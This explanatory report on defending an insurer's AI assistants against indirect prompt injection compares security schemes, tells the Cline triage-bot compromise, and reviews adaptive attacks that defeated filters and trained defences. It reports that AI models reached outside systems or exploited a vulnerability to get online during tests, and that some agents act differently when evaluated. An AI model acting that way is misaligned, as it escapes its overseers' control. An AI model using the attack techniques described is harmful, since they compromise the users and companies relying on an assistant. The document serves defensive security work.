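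AWS calls the matrix a mental model, and following it is voluntary. The insurer's prototype and decision assistant belong in Scope 1, because they only produce information and recommendations. The customer-service assistant sends replies without approval, which puts it in Scope 3 if a customer's email counts as a human request. If only the insurer's staff can make such a request, the assistant starts its own work and belongs in Scope 4. Scope 4 is the safer choice, because the person who sent the email may be the attacker.

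### Official standards and guidance

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), formally named EN 304 223. It replaced TS 104 223, a technical specification from April 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard's content to a UK government code of practice and to earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA.

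The ETSI standard sets a single baseline, with no levels. Beyond that, the company operating a system analyses the threats and chooses its controls, considering their cost and its own tolerance for risk. All three of the insurer's systems therefore start from the same requirements. The standard isn't designed for academics testing systems that nobody will deploy, but this exception doesn't cover the prototype, which the insurer is building for later use.

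In the introduction, ETSI names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but none of the numbered provisions mentions it. Several still apply. One requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Another requires technical measures to make human oversight work wherever a company relies on it to control a risk.

Many provisions use the word "shall", which makes them conditions for meeting the standard rather than legal duties. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no underlying directive or regulation. ETSI gave standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard nationally and withdraw conflicting national standards, but this deadline does not apply to companies that use AI.

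The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls tailored from a standard baseline. The project was known as COSAiS until October 2026, when NIST renamed it after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

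NIST plans overlays for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, so the type of system would determine which overlay applies. The only draft on the project page is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for discussion in January, so the insurer has no overlay to apply to its assistants yet. The finished overlays will be optional, as NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

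The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on agents isn't binding either. It classifies each action rather than the whole system, so a single agent can perform some actions freely and need approval for others.

Other schemes don't sort controls on a scale from low to high risk. A 2026 guideline on technical measures from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン*, groups them by who carries them out. Developers train models to resist malicious instructions, while providers write protective system prompts and check inputs, outputs and outside data. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, uses four labels for how sensitive information is, but its rules on validating untrusted input, and on blocking or cleaning any injection that validation detects, apply at all four.

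### The insurer's systems compared

None of the schemes in this table is binding by itself, although a contract could require a company to follow one. The placements are judgements based on each scheme's published criteria.

| Scheme | What raises the required protection | Prototype | Customer-service assistant | Decision assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Sensitive data, consequential decisions, sophisticated attackers, regulated sector | Level 1 | Level 2, or 3 on a literal reading | Level 3 |
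| AWS matrix | More agency and autonomy | Scope 1 | Scope 3 or 4 | Scope 1 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The operator's own risk analysis | Baseline | Baseline plus chosen controls | Baseline plus chosen controls |
| NIST overlays | The type of AI system | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| Joint guidance on agents | Impact, likelihood and reversibility of each action | Sandbox tests | Beyond the advised low-risk, non-sensitive use | A person approves the payment |

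### Autonomy or consequences

AWS and OWASP disagree most about the decision assistant. The AWS matrix ranks it below the customer-service assistant because a claims handler decides before any money is paid. OWASP's AISVS ranks it at least as high as the customer-service assistant because the decisions are consequential whoever makes them.

Ranking by autonomy reflects how much harm a system can do before anyone intervenes, so it puts the customer-service assistant first. Autonomy also affects which controls are useful. The decision assistant can't act, so it makes no payments and sends no emails that software could block, and much of OWASP's agent chapter wouldn't help protect it.

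Ranking by consequences accounts for how much an attacker can gain and how much damage each successful attack does. It also does not depend on the reviewer noticing an injection. The AWS matrix places a system in a lower scope if it has a reviewer, whether that person reads every document or approves whatever appears on the screen.

The two rankings correspond to different parts of the formula for expected yearly loss. Autonomy mostly affects how often attacks succeed and how often an attacker can repeat them. Consequences determine the harm from each successful attack and, because higher stakes attract attackers, the share of items that are malicious. A scheme based on only one of these factors can rank systems in the wrong order.

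In the insurer example, which uses invented figures, suppose that 25% of injections corrupt the decision assistant's recommendation and that the handler reviewing it catches four out of five corrupted recommendations. Injections then succeed 5% of the time, the rate used earlier, and the decision assistant's expected loss is 20 times the customer-service assistant's. To make the two losses equal, the handler would have to catch 99 out of every 100 corrupted recommendations, which would reduce the success rate to 0.25%.

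In its other guidance, on approval workflows, AWS recognises that reviewers are fallible. It warns that sending every action to a person, whatever the risk, produces fatigue and rubber-stamping, and it advises against showing reviewers a proposed action without the data sources and possible consequences. It recommends matching the approval process to the risk of the action, which makes consequences a factor again in choosing controls.

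Yet a high level in a consequence-based scheme doesn't guarantee the right control. OWASP's draft rule on approvals requires software to show the exact recipient and amount. This would expose a payment that an injection had redirected to another bank account, but not a corrupted recommendation to pay a false claim, because the claimant's name and the amount would both be correct. ETSI's advice to make outputs easy for the responsible person to assess is closer to what a claims handler needs.

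The most sensible approach is to base the amount of protection a system gets on the consequences of failure, and the kind of protection on the system's autonomy. The insurer should spend heavily on the decision assistant, mainly on helping handlers check recommendations against the evidence. For the customer-service assistant, the insurer should focus on limiting which files the assistant can read, where it can send them and how many it can send before someone investigates.

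### Do the schemes reduce incidents?

OWASP, AWS, ETSI and NIST present no evidence with these schemes that organisations following them have fewer or smaller incidents. An auditor can check whether a control that OWASP requires is present and working as described, but an insurer could meet the requirement to screen inputs with a filter that an adaptive attack would easily defeat. OWASP publishes a research wiki that links each requirement to known attacks and notes open questions and immature tools. The wiki explains why a control might help, but doesn't measure how much it helps.

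A fair comparison would be difficult. Companies that adopt a standard early may be more careful in other ways, which would make the standard look better than it is. But they would also apply the highest levels to the systems that attract the most attacks, which could make those levels look ineffective.

Successful attacks may also be too rare to count easily. On the insurer's figures, each live assistant suffers one every two years. Researchers would need to follow about 95 similar systems with a scheme and 95 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that the scheme had halved this rate, at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer with two live assistants can't detect such a change from its own incident records, so it has to test its controls by attacking them.

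## Prototypes, and the tests before release

The insurer should test each of its systems by attacking it before release. Until then, the easiest protection is to give an unfinished system no access to anything an attacker would want.

Suppose the insurer's prototype follows an injected instruction in a made-up claim. It can read only other made-up claims and has nowhere to send them, so the worst outcome is a wrong test result and a few pounds of wasted computing. A filter that halved the success rate of such attacks would save almost nothing.

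### The minimum for a prototype

This reasoning holds only if the isolation is real. Six rules are enough to make it so:

1. The prototype uses only made-up or public data. Developers download public material in advance, so the agent doesn't have to browse for it.
2. It holds no live credentials. Its passwords and keys work only in the test environment.
3. It has no route to real systems or recipients. Any email it sends goes to a test mailbox.
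4. The model provider, or software outside the agent, enforces a spending cap.
5. One named person is responsible for the prototype and can switch it off.
6. A log records each call to the model and each use of a tool, and the agent can't edit it.

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* calls for read-only access, fixed limits on time and resources, and local activity logs in Scope 1, its lowest scope. OpenAI tells companies to record an accountable owner for pilots as well as production systems.

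Most prototypes need one exception to the second rule, because calling a commercial model requires a key tied to a billing account. Software outside the agent should hold that key, and the spending cap limits the loss if someone steals it anyway. The cap also helps against what the Australian Signals Directorate calls sponge attacks, which deliberately use up computing power or paid calls, and against bugs that make the agent repeat a task all night.

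### Layers that can wait

Detectors that screen inputs can wait, because an injection can damage only test output. Working without them also lets developers see how the model itself responds to an attack, which a filter would hide. Human approval can also wait, because the prototype takes no action that matters and approving fake payments would mostly train people to approve requests by habit. Software that looks for unusual behaviour needs a record of normal behaviour, which doesn't exist yet. Permissions tailored to each user or step would be premature while the prototype has no users and its steps change every week. A company that has adopted AISVS has less freedom to postpone these defences, since level 1 requires input screening and enforced rules on tool calls.

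Developers should decide early to route every tool call through ordinary software outside the model, even if that software allows almost everything at first. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes such an outer layer as a "security box" through which all of an agent's dealings with the outside world pass. Adding a rule to an existing layer is much easier than building the layer into a finished system and then finding every route around it.

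### When a prototype stops being one

A system can leave the prototype tier without any change to its code, most obviously when it is given real data. For example, a developer might copy 50 real claims into the test set because the invented ones are too tidy. Strangers wrote parts of those claims, so the model now reads untrusted content, and its logs contain the claimants' medical details.

Real users have the same effect, even if nobody has announced a launch. A claims handler might hear about the prototype, paste in a customer's question and email the customer the answer. The prototype has no email tool, but its output still reaches a real customer through the handler.

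A shared credential is harder to spot, because a key labelled "test" may also work on live systems. OpenAI warns against giving agents shared or long-lived credentials. The owner should try the test key on the live systems and confirm that they reject it.

The fourth change is an open network connection, which lets an agent send data out and reach other people's systems. Sibenco describes two cases disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations after receiving internet access by mistake, which is a reason to check from inside the sandbox that connections fail. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get online during a test. This is a reason to keep the other five rules even when that check passes, because a capable agent may find a way out that its developers don't know about.

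After any of these changes, the owner should reverse the change or take the system through the production review. An article in New Business recommends deciding, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, who can stop it, and giving those people the power and the incentive to intervene.

### The Cline case

Cline, the coding assistant mentioned earlier, shows how a small helper tool can have a path to something valuable. Two accounts describe what happened in early 2026, one by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness, and the other by Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem* on the company's blog.

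On 21 December 2025, Cline set up a language model to sort the bug reports on its GitHub page, where anyone with an account could file one. The model could also run shell commands, so it could start any program on the temporary machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore control what that machine ran by putting an injection in the title of a report. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, the model followed the injected instructions every time.

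Officially, the tool could read Cline's code and write on bug reports, but it couldn't change the code. But Cline had no barrier between the tool and its release process. On GitHub, the sorting job shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to save time, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline, would then load them and run the attacker's code.

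Those credentials also gave more access than necessary. Two marketplaces for editor extensions tied them to the publisher instead of a single product. On npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions. Khan concluded that anyone who stole the nightly credentials could send an update to every user.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the tool and started to replace its credentials. But according to Rizwan, staff deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check their work didn't list the exposed credential, so it showed no active ones. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline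 replied that it had revoked them all.

On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and stayed up for about eight hours. Cline checked its other releases since December and found no others that were unauthorised.

Neither account proves that the intruder used a prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the sorting tool the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it. Either way, the path was open for 50 days, and for most of that time Cline had not acted on Khan's report of it.

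Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell. Its release jobs no longer use the cache, it publishes to npm without long-lived credentials, and staff must now test a revoked credential directly. Khan also suggested publishing nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that work only for that name. None of these changes depends on detecting an injection.

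### The gate to production

Before connecting its customer-service assistant to real customers, the insurer should have a threat model, a list of the actions the assistant can take, results from adversarial tests, and a tested way to stop the assistant and revoke its access.

A threat model traces how a stranger's text could lead to a harmful effect and identifies the control that would prevent it. OpenAI recommends first modelling each part separately: the credentials, the environment where the agent runs, the points where software allows or blocks requests, and the tools. In the insurer's assistant, one path runs from a garage's email to the model, then to a request for a claim file, and finally to a reply. One control limits the assistant to one file per conversation, and another allows replies only to the address on the claim. Both still work even if the model follows every injected instruction.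 Any path without such a control needs one before release. The threat model should also list who owns each control and which changes will reopen the review.

The list of reachable actions should be based on what the agent's credentials and surroundings permit, because the official list of tools may be much shorter. For Cline's sorting tool, a list based on its GitHub permissions would have included reading code and writing on bug reports. The shell and the shared cache also made it possible to publish software to all users. OpenAI also wants companies to test capabilities in combination, which can reveal ways to steal data, such as the lethal trifecta.

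The third requirement is a set of attacks hidden in realistic content, because a crude command in an otherwise empty email tests very little. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 language models in 41 scenarios. The organisers put the attacks where an outsider could plausibly write, such as emails, product reviews and comments in code. They also chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

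In most scenarios, a program checked which tools the agent had used, and a separate check scored whether its final answer hid the attack. A company testing its own system should also check what the agent did, because the answer may look normal even when an attack succeeds. The insurer could hide injections in repair estimates and forwarded emails, then inspect the outgoing mail and the record of which files the assistant opened.

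Some attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors. Dziemian and colleagues consider the results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less but may have more than one turn. The insurer's testers can have all the information the participants had, and should use it. They should also be good at attacking, since a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the competition's results.

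For each attack, testers should record whether the model attempted the harmful action and whether the action went through. The model will probably attempt harmful actions now and then whatever the developers do. But an action should never go through where a deterministic control forbids it, so a single case means the control has a bug, which the insurer should fix before release.

The last requirement is a drill in stopping the agent and revoking its access, which OpenAI points out are separate operations. A token that the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and work already under way may continue after someone revokes the credential. The insurer could start a task, stop the agent halfway, revoke its credentials, and then try each old credential on the live systems to confirm that they refuse it. Cline's staff relied on the management page and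 missed the credential that still worked. The team should also write down who responds to an incident and what has to happen before the agent can resume.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. This doesn't show that the success rate is zero, but it does make a high rate implausible. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

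(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, p is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of p, which here is 1%.

The last column of the table shows what the bound would mean against a persistent attacker, if the true rate were as high as the bound allows and each new attack were independent:

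| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance that at least one of 100 new attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A system can also pass by luck. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the competition, 300 independent attempts would still all fail about 22% of the time.

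The attempts are often not fully independent. If the testers write 30 attacks and run each one ten times, they have 300 results but only 30 different ideas. Repeating an attack is still useful, because a model can respond differently to the same text. But if the ten runs of each attack always agree, the bound is nearly 10% instead of 1%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. An attack adapted to the insurer's defences may succeed far more often. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, and that some agents behave differently when evaluated. Running more attempts of the same kind does not fix these problems.

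If one attempt in 300 succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The developers should find out why the attack worked, fix that, and test again with new attacks. It would be a mistake to block that one text, rerun the same 300 and report a clean result, because the developers have already seen those attacks.

A rate of 1% might be acceptable for the customer-service assistant, since the expected loss would be £200 a year on the earlier figures. But an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts could expect ten successes, costing £20,000, so the insurer should consider the test result together with the number of attempts the system allows before someone notices.

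### Gaining and losing autonomy

A system that passes the gate may still need to receive its planned powers gradually. AWS recommends starting an agent in Scope 1 or 2, where it can only inform people or must wait for their approval, and moving it to higher scopes as the company gains experience. AWS calls this progressive autonomy. The insurer's assistant could begin by drafting replies for employees to send.

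AWS wants agents to earn autonomy separately for each type of operation. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the record is good for long enough, people can review that operation afterwards instead of approving it in advance, and later they may leave it to the agent. The insurer might let the assistant confirm appointments by itself while employees still approve replies that contain medical details. AWS expects some limits to be permanent, however well the agent has performed, because the possible consequences are unacceptable.

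This record is good evidence of competence but weak evidence of security. In the insurer's figures, one email in 10,000 is malicious, so the emails behind 5,000 approved drafts would more likely than not include no attacks. The record can also look better than it should if employees approve drafts without reading them. Giving the agent more autonomy therefore requires both a good record and new adversarial tests at the proposed level of autonomy.

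Reducing a system's autonomy should be faster than extending it. Under what AWS calls graceful degradation, a system automatically loses autonomy when software detects a security event. It may need more approvals, have fewer actions available or shut down. The insurer's assistant could go back to drafting replies, which would keep customer service running while someone investigates. However, an attacker could send obvious injections to trigger the restriction and leave employees with about 400 replies to approve each working day. The insurer could limit the damage by restricting only the affected type of operation.

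To turn a production system back into a prototype, its owner has to remove the real data, users and credentials, including customer details in the agent's memory and logs. Cutting the agent's autonomy isn't enough. The memory may also contain an injection. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping earlier versions and being able to restore a known-good one, which helps here if the saved version includes the memory.

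Even a system that stays at the same level needs new reviews. AWS argues that evaluation can't be a "one-time gate", because model updates, edited prompts, new tools and new data sources can all introduce new ways to fail. These changes affect different parts of the original review:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| New model or edited prompt | The measured success rate | Adversarial tests |
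| New tool, or new powers in an existing one | The list of reachable actions | Tests of the tool alone and in combination |
| New data source | The list of people who can write what the model reads | Threat model, then attacks placed in that source |
| New credential | The limits on access, and the way to revoke it | Access checks and the revocation drill |

A new model doesn't change rules that ordinary software enforces, such as the limit of one claim file per conversation. But it makes the 300 clean attempts out of date, even if the provider calls the update an improvement. If the provider lets customers stay on a fixed version, the insurer can test the new one before switching.

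Changes made by other companies can also affect the risk. In November 2025, GitHub changed when it deletes files from a full cache, and Khan says this made tampering much easier for attackers who couldn't delete the files themselves. Cline introduced its sorting tool a month later, and a reviewer who knew only the old rules would have underestimated the risk of letting it share a cache with the release job.

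## Production systems: lowering the chance that an injection works

Once the insurer's customer-service assistant goes live, anyone with an email address can try an injection on it. Developers can make an injection less likely to work at four points: when they train or choose the model, when they assemble the prompt, when a message arrives, and when the model produces an answer or asks to use a tool. An attacker who adapts can get past most of these defences, but the defences fail in different ways, and some burden legitimate users much more than others.

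### Training the model to rank instructions

Model developers train models to weigh instructions according to their source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five levels. The platform's rules come first, followed by the developer's system prompt (the standing instructions for an application), the settings for an individual user, the user's message, and finally data and tool outputs. If instructions from two levels conflict, the model must follow the higher one; otherwise it follows both.

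The rule for compatible instructions leaves a gap. Suppose a garage's email asks the assistant to include the customer's claim history in its reply. If neither the developer nor the customer has forbidden this, there is no conflict for the ranking to resolve. The developer could tell the model never to follow instructions in emails, but then the assistant couldn't do its job of answering the requests in them.

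The ranking of instructions is only a learned tendency, so a model may not follow it even when instructions plainly conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request. Attackers can also lie about where a text comes from. One example in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to rank instructions, is made to look like a series of system instructions with increasingly high priority numbers.

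### Marking untrusted content

Developers can also help the model tell the parts of a prompt apart. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both methods cost little to run because they add only a little text to each prompt.

The markers are still just text for the model to interpret. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past prompt sandwiching with injections that presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required. Reminding the model of the task does not stop this kind of attack.

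### Screening what comes in

The simplest screen is a list of forbidden phrases. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, tested one in an online game whose players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Software blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", and any answer containing the password itself. About a third of attackers still succeeded when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini. Players could get round the check on answers by asking for the password backwards.

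The list also blocked 2.4% of ordinary requests from legitimate users. It blocked 24% of a set of 60 harmless requests written to look suspicious, such as a question about how to protect a password.

Lists of blocked phrases fail because the same instruction can be written in countless ways. The automated attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study used other languages, misspellings and encodings. Many of the successful ones contained nothing a list would catch, because they read like routine administrative notes. Honest people also use the blocked phrases often. A list that blocked "ignore my previous" would stop a customer trying to correct a policy number they had emailed.

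A classifier is more flexible than a phrase list because it can recognise reworded attacks that the list would miss. It is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, and it gives each new message a score. But it usually judges the message out of context. "Please send the repair estimate to this address" may be a reasonable request or an attempted theft, depending on who wrote it and whose estimate it is.

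### Checking answers and proposed tool calls

A check on the output only has to recognise an unacceptable result, not the attack that caused it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary application code withstood the attacks. It checked each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

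That result is impressive, but the task is narrow. A filter can look for a password or an access key because it has a known form, though even this needs care, since Gandalf players got around it by asking for the password backwards. A customer's medical history has no fixed form, and whether an answer may contain it depends on who is asking. For the insurer, the useful output checks are those with definite answers, such as whether a reply contains an access key, a link to an unknown website or someone else's claim number.

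Some defences check the tool calls a model proposes. One of these, MELON, runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the same material. If the model proposes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material, and MELON flags an injection. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only when the model isn't summarising.

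Other monitors apply fixed rules to each tool call from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes testing these monitors against an attacker who knows the rules. The attacker would revise the injection by trying it against the working monitor, and would also try to falsify the labels that record where data came from and persuade people to endorse harmful actions. The paper warns that filters also once looked secure because fixed attacks rarely succeeded against them.

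### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues then published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They argued that researchers were testing defences with old attack texts, or with automated attacks that nobody had designed for the defence in question. The 12 defences they attacked were of four types:

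- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, and RPO, which searches automatically for protective wording.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering:** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, which are separate detectors.
- **Secret knowledge:** MELON and DataSentinel, which rely on a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

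RPO and Circuit Breakers are designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. The other ten defences target prompt injection.

All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts. Gradient attacks, which the study tried only against RPO, use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In the search attack, a language model writes new versions of earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per case. The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

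MetaSecAlign originally reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded in 2% of cases, but the search attack raised this to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% against RPO. In its original evaluation, DataSentinel missed almost no attacks, but the new attacks got past it every time.

The search attack gives the clearest comparison, because Nasr and colleagues ran it against several defences on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. In this table, success rates are shares of attacked cases, and the median covers only the cases where the search succeeded:

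| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median tries before success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
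| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it. PromptGuard left the agent nearly as useful but stopped very few attacks. The choice of model also mattered. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every case, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise it again.

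People did better than the search software. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both attacked, while the software succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because up to several hundred of them worked on each case. Three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the software.

A defence can stop most attempts even if at least one succeeds in every test case. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an attacker would need about 250 submissions per success instead of nine. But these rates are noisy. Submissions against another Gemini model succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it, most likely because different people made the two sets of submissions.

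In the search attack, the attacking program received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try against a filter, an advantage that a stranger emailing the insurer would not have. Applications should therefore avoid telling senders why they blocked a message. This won't be enough by itself, because the competition's participants succeeded without being told which defences they faced. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

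### Tests since then

Other researchers have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though not always as wide. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences against indirect injection in 2025, with a success rate above 50% against each. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against nearly all of the defences. It also found that defences that do well on one benchmark often fail on others.

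*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack against each defence with the strongest adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. These rates are lower than Nasr and colleagues', but the models and attacks were different, so they don't show that defences have improved. The paper attributes the weaknesses to defences that judge the incoming text without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's task, and to training examples that cover too few attack strategies.

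Models themselves have improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks were written for older models, so testing with them is now much like testing with a fixed list of attacks.

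Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger attacker. It consists of sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which share notes, look at one another's best attempts and have 320 tries between them for each scenario. The researchers tested it against seven models in 100 invented scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon powered the attacking agents, they succeeded against Argon itself in 34% of scenarios. Against the other six models, including the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they succeeded in 90% to 99%.

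These rates don't directly measure the risk for a deployed product, because the researchers had switched off Gemini's defences outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant record someone's blood pressure. A model that would refuse to steal a file may still do that, so the rates could be lower for openly harmful actions. Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker can build a harmful action out of harmless-looking steps. In a separate test with all of Google's defences switched on, a version of their attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with only 25 tries per scenario.

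The attacker's strength mattered a lot. When three weaker Gemini models powered the attacking agents, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over the first 150 tries. When Argon powered them, attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios in the same number of tries. If the insurer uses a weak model to generate its test attacks, it could get a perfect result for a system that a better-equipped attacker would break.

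### Nine real alarms and a thousand false ones

Even a detector that nobody is trying to evade can be hard to use, because attacks are so rare. On the insurer's invented figures, 10 of the 100,000 emails that reach customer service each year are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless emails. The chance that a flagged message is an attack is

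(0.9 × 10) ÷ (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990) ≈ 0.9%

The same detector would do much better on large claims, where 10 items in 2,000 are malicious:

| | Customer-service emails | Large claims |
|---|---|---|
| Items a year | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious items | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless items flagged | About 1,000 | About 20 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 0.9% | 31% |

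Customer service employees would see about four flagged emails per working day and a real attack roughly once every 28 working days. They would soon learn to expect each flag to be a false alarm. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless email in 11,000.

If each check takes five minutes and an hour of staff time costs £25, reviewing the flagged emails costs about £2,100 a year. The expected loss from injections in customer service is £1,000 a year, so the reviews would cost more than they could save unless attackers repeated a successful injection many times. Reviewing the 29 flagged claims would cost about £60 and could prevent most of an expected loss of £20,000.

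Instead of reviewing or blocking a flagged email, the insurer could let the assistant answer it without access to any claim files, and pass it to an employee only if the answer requires a claim file. Most of the thousand honest customers would notice little difference, and an injection that the detector caught could not reach a file.

The 90% detection rate is also the number in this calculation most likely to change. If attackers adapt and the detector catches only one attack in ten, the insurer gets one real alarm a year and still gets the thousand false ones.

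### What strict filtering costs legitimate users

Pfister and colleagues built a model for weighing this cost, which they call the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model, or D-SEC. It treats attackers and legitimate users as separate groups and looks at whole sessions, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and try again. The developer chooses the defence with the highest value of

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

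Q is security, measured as the share of attackers who never succeed. R is usefulness, the share of legitimate sessions that run without a block. A system that blocks everything has perfect security and no usefulness. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the developer cares about legitimate users compared with stopping attackers.

In their game, one defence was a checker that asked the same language model, in a separate call, whether the player was extracting the password. With GPT-4o-mini, 56% of attackers failed against it, and it let through 98% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Another defence gave the chatbot a long, strict system prompt. 88% of attackers failed against it, but only 88% of the suspicious-looking requests got a proper answer. The strict prompt has the higher value of V when λ is below about 0.76, and the checker does when λ is above that.

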